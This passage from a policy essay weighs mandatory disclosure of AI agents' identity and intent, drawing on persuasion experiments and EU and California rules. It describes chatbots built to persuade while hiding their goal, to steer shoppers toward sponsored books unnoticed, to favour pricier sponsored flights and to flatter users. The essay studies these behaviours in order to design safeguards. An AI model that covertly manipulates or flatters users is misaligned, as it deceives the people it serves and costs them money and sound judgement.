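- Loss of trust in genuine humans: the owner hangs up on a real loan officer who sounds scripted. Disclosure could prevent this if people learned to expect it from every AI agent.

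### Disclosing identity and disclosing intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) directly compared the two kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI for two to six turns about one of 60 political issues. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to win support for a policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Only the information around the chat window differed between participants.

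| Group | What participants saw | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | The same label, plus the chatbot's goal, its instructions and its order to hide the goal | 6.3 points |

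The AI label had practically no effect. The results rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. This is probably because the label gave them no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabeled group falsely remembered seeing a label. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when people learn that what they took for a human is software.

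The intent disclosure cut the shift roughly in half. People who saw it found the conversation more manipulative and thought of more counterarguments, but they did not leave it sooner. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and favored stronger penalties for it.

It is unclear which part of the disclosure worked, because the card revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal all at once. The instruction may have put people off more than the goal did, and an honest business would have no such instruction to reveal. A smaller shift also does not necessarily mean less harm, since some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons.

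The topics were political, and the researchers chose issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. The findings may not apply to shopping. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite advertising research in which disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was already obvious. Customers know that a mattress shop's chat agent is there to sell mattresses, so disclosing this would probably change little. They would learn more from being told that an apparently neutral adviser earns a commission on one brand.

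### Steering shoppers toward sponsored products

The best evidence on shopping comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. Its 2,012 participants, all Americans who read e-books, each chose a book from a large catalog in early 2026 and expected to receive it. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

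Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column shows how accurate they were, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
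| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade. Only 22.3% of people who used the unlabeled, openly persuasive version noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% of those who used the version that hid its persuasion. But hiding the persuasion also cut the chatbot's advantage over the search page by about half.

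The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The comparison is also less reliable because the labeled group took part in a second experiment, two weeks after the unlabeled group had finished.

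The "Sponsored" labels may have helped so little because they marked the promoted book but didn't show that the chatbots had undersold the others. The chatbots steered people largely by adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly, and these tactics predicted choices better than praise for the sponsored book did.

It is hard to say how much the steering harmed anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the rest. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they had not learned everything they cared about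 from the labels.

A real seller would promote whatever earns it the most, and customers could then get worse terms. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 AI models. When their instructions gently favored a sponsored flight, most of the models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much.

An older experiment had already shown that an AI can steer people even when they know whom it serves. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain chose between two Haruki Murakami novels after talking to a shopping assistant, built on GPT-4, that favored one of them. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favored the other. All participants were told in the instructions that the assistant served a seller who preferred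 to sell some books over others, yet 39% did not notice the steering. Those who did notice were still more likely to choose the book it favored. The purchase was hypothetical, so participants had little reason to resist.

### Why do warnings about intent often fail?

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between how people perceive an AI and how it influences them. They asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and instructed the chatbot to take their side. The banner above the chat had four versions. One gave no warning, one identified the chatbot as AI, one warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added to that warning that such agreement can harm relationships.

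The AI label again had no measurable effect. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But they remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

Intent disclosure may have worked better in the political experiment because it was more specific. The card named the position the chatbot would defend, so readers could recognize each argument as part of the plan. The banner described only what the chatbot might do, and a user could easily think the chatbot was right this time. People may also resist persuasion more when they have an opinion to defend than when an AI flatters them or recommends an appealing novel. No experiment seems to have tested these explanations separately.

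If specificity is what matters, telling the bakery owner that "this assistant may have commercial interests" would help little. Saying "this assistant earns more if you choose the three-year loan" would be more useful, because the owner could then ask about a one-year loan.

### When does an AI label matter?

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a one-sentence disclosure that the agent was an AI reduced the loan company's sales by about four-fifths, but the same information had no effect in the political chats. Many of the loan customers probably hadn't known they were dealing with an AI, and they could act on the disclosure at once by refusing the loan or hanging up. People in the political chats already knew they were talking to an AI, and they could judge its arguments without knowing who had written them.

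A label can tell readers something new without making a message less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI was the author, so the label gave many readers new information. But the message changed opinions by about as much with the label as without it. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and the label described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have reassured people.

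Labels matter more when something's value as evidence depends on its origin. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph supports a claim because a camera recorded the scene, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A loan officer's assurance is between the two, because customers can check the interest rate themselves but have to rely on the officer's judgment about whether the loan suits them.

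Whether people think they are talking to an AI can also affect their beliefs when there is nothing to buy or refuse. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when people knew that their partner was an AI and by nearly 13 when they believed it was human. They saw the supposed human as more neutral. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and who may have been harder to persuade in general. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no meaningful difference when people debated conspiracy theories of all kinds.

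Whether a label tells people something new and whether they can act on it therefore only roughly predict when it will matter, but they do suggest how to make disclosure more useful. California's AB 1609 lets customers of large companies act on the information by asking for a person. PYMNTS reports that the software companies Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

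Customers can sometimes protect themselves too. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short requests that customers can type to avoid sponsored recommendations. The most effective request cut the rate of these recommendations by a factor of about 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Customers who know that a chatbot has sponsors have a reason to try this.

### The case for a mandate

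People may want to know whom they are dealing with even if the answer doesn't change what persuades them or what they buy. The bakery owner might tell a loan officer about a divorce or a bad year in the hope of understanding, but might not tell software that keeps a transcript. The owner may have a right to make that choice whether or not the loan was a good one. This argument from autonomy supports disclosure at the start of a call, since the owner may already have said too much before thinking to ask.

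Respect for people's autonomy is also a reason to disclose intent. In July 2026, 15 advocacy groups wrote that "consumers have a right to know the commercial interest behind the content they consume", according to MLex's *EU online commerce law must force clear labeling of influencer marketing* (2026). They were referring to influencers' paid posts, but the same reasoning applies to an AI agent that earns a commission. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise argue that covert influence is objectionable because it hides its purpose, which an AI label does not reveal.

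A mandate also makes businesses easier to hold to account. A recording of a call may be enough to prove that a business didn't disclose its use of an AI agent. Manipulation is harder to prove because a regulator has to show that a sales pitch went too far, and people will disagree about where the limit is.

Intent disclosure could help even customers who never read it. A bank that had to publish the instruction "get the highest rate the customer will accept" might prefer to write a different one. People who saw the political chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, so a business would have reason to worry that publishing such an instruction would hurt its reputation.

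A business could get around such a rule by writing harmless instructions and rewarding the agent for high rates in some other way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want these disclosures to be binding and open to audits.

### Objections and replies

**Disclosure can make people turn down good offers.** *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. If a loan was cheap, the customers who refused it because a bot was calling lost money. Distrust also makes an AI less effective at correcting false beliefs. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this by having ChatGPT give accurate corrections of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of the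 2,144 participants first read that the model was biased against their own party. The stronger version of this warning made the corrections 28% less effective. People who send an agent to bargain for them may also get worse offers once it discloses that it is an AI.

A supporter of mandatory disclosure can reply that customers are free to refuse a good offer for a poor reason, as they do when they dislike a salesperson's manner. Luo and colleagues measured lost sales, and a lost sale harms the customer only if the loan was better than the alternatives. This argument is weaker for a tenant who needs an agent to bargain and gets a worse deal because the agent's use was disclosed. Exempting individuals who use agents to bargain with businesses would prevent much of this harm.

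Customers may soon ignore disclosures if every call and chat begins with the same sentence, much as they click away cookie notices. None of these persuasion experiments tested disclosures over months of repeated use, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that even their intent disclosure might lose its effect.

Lawmakers can limit disclosure fatigue by requiring one short sentence at the start and saving longer warnings for high-stakes decisions. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a position paper on commercial influence in AI answers, proposes labels only where there is a concrete sign of such influence, such as a sponsored link. It also recommends testing the labels' wording and placement, because too many labels can backfire. Fatigue matters less if the purpose of disclosure is to protect autonomy, because people who ignore a disclosure still had the chance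 to use it.

**Fraudsters won't comply.** Someone who clones a child's voice to demand a ransom will not disclose that the voice is AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI labels in social media, explains that people can easily leave out labels they apply to their own content, so the labels' reliability depends on enforcement. Enforcement is hardest against criminals abroad.

Disclosure laws are unlikely to stop criminals who use AI agents for fraud, but supporters can fairly answer that they don't need to. Most dealings with AI agents are probably with ordinary businesses, which can be found and have something to lose if they break the law. For fraud, it makes more sense to rely on banks that delay suspicious payments, phone companies that block false numbers and families that agree on a code word.

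**When some AI agents disclose what they are, those that don't may seem more human.** *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on warnings attached to disputed content. When only some items carried a warning, people found the unmarked items more credible, even after the researchers had explained how the labeling worked. Customers might similarly assume that a caller is a person unless it says it is an AI, which would help the businesses and criminals that ignore the law.

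But assuming that callers who disclose nothing are human would also help genuine staff. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* reports that customers now mistake call-center workers for bots, and quotes one worker's complaint that they "just end up yelling at me and hanging up". If 400 of 1,000 callers are AI agents and 80% of those disclose it, 680 callers disclose nothing, and 80 of them are agents. The chance that a caller who discloses nothing is an AI therefore falls from 40% to about 12%. People would be right to trust these callers more on average, but the 80 agents among them would be acting for people or companies that broke the law, and fraud is probably more common among these 80 than among the original 400.

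Wider coverage and better enforcement would reduce that number. Telling the public that a caller may be an AI even without a disclosure seems less promising, because explanations did not help with disputed content.

### Rules about what an agent may do

A law can also restrict the steering itself, so that customers don't have to defend themselves against it. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating an agent's recommendations from the seller's commercial goals, having independent auditors check its instructions, or banning certain persuasive techniques. The disclosure experiments do not show that any of these would work, but all three would act on the agent's behavior, which the "Sponsored" labels did not change.

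The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model. That ban could plausibly cover a chat agent that plays down every product except the most profitable one. The proposal would also require influencers to disclose their commercial intent in each post. It would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border violations.

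Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes for the digital rights group EDRi that the EU proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The article also cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year. That estimate covers the whole package, including rules on subscriptions and games, so it is weak evidence of the value of disclosure. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken a position on the proposal.

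### A rough estimate of the total effect

A mandate can reduce harm only in dealings that it covers, where the business complies, the disclosure is news to the customer and the customer benefits from knowing. Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate of the total effect. The following numbers are invented:

- The law covers 50% of dealings with AI agents. Many laws leave out small firms, business customers or phone calls.
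- Businesses comply in 80% of the dealings it covers.
- The disclosure is news to 40% of the people who receive it.
- It reduces harm to those people by 25%.

If harm is spread evenly across dealings, the total reduction is:

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.04, or 4%

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Case | Covered | Compliance | News to | Harm cut for them | Total reduction |
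|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 80% | 40% | 25% | 4% |
| The law covers every dealing | 100% | 80% | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Most harm comes from firms that ignore the law | 50% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 1% |
| Intent disclosure that works as in the political chats | 50% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Intent disclosure that works as in the book experiment | 50% | 80% | 90% | 10% | 3.6% |

In the last two rows, a drop in persuasion counts as an equal drop in harm, which favors disclosure. The two rows differ by a factor of five because of one uncertain number, so an experiment that tested specific intent disclosures on real purchases would be especially valuable.

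The estimate also leaves out the extra credibility that undisclosed agents might gain. In the original example, 60% of dealings take place without a required disclosure. If harm in those dealings rose by 5%, that would add 3% to total harm and leave a net reduction of only 1%. An increase of about 6.7% would cancel the law's benefit.

The law reduces deception about identity by much more. If people are equally likely to mistake an agent for a human whether or not the law covers that agent, the law corrects 40% of those mistakes (0.50 × 0.80), including those where knowing the truth changes nothing else. Someone who considers such a mistake a serious wrong in itself will value the law far more than someone who counts only money lost.
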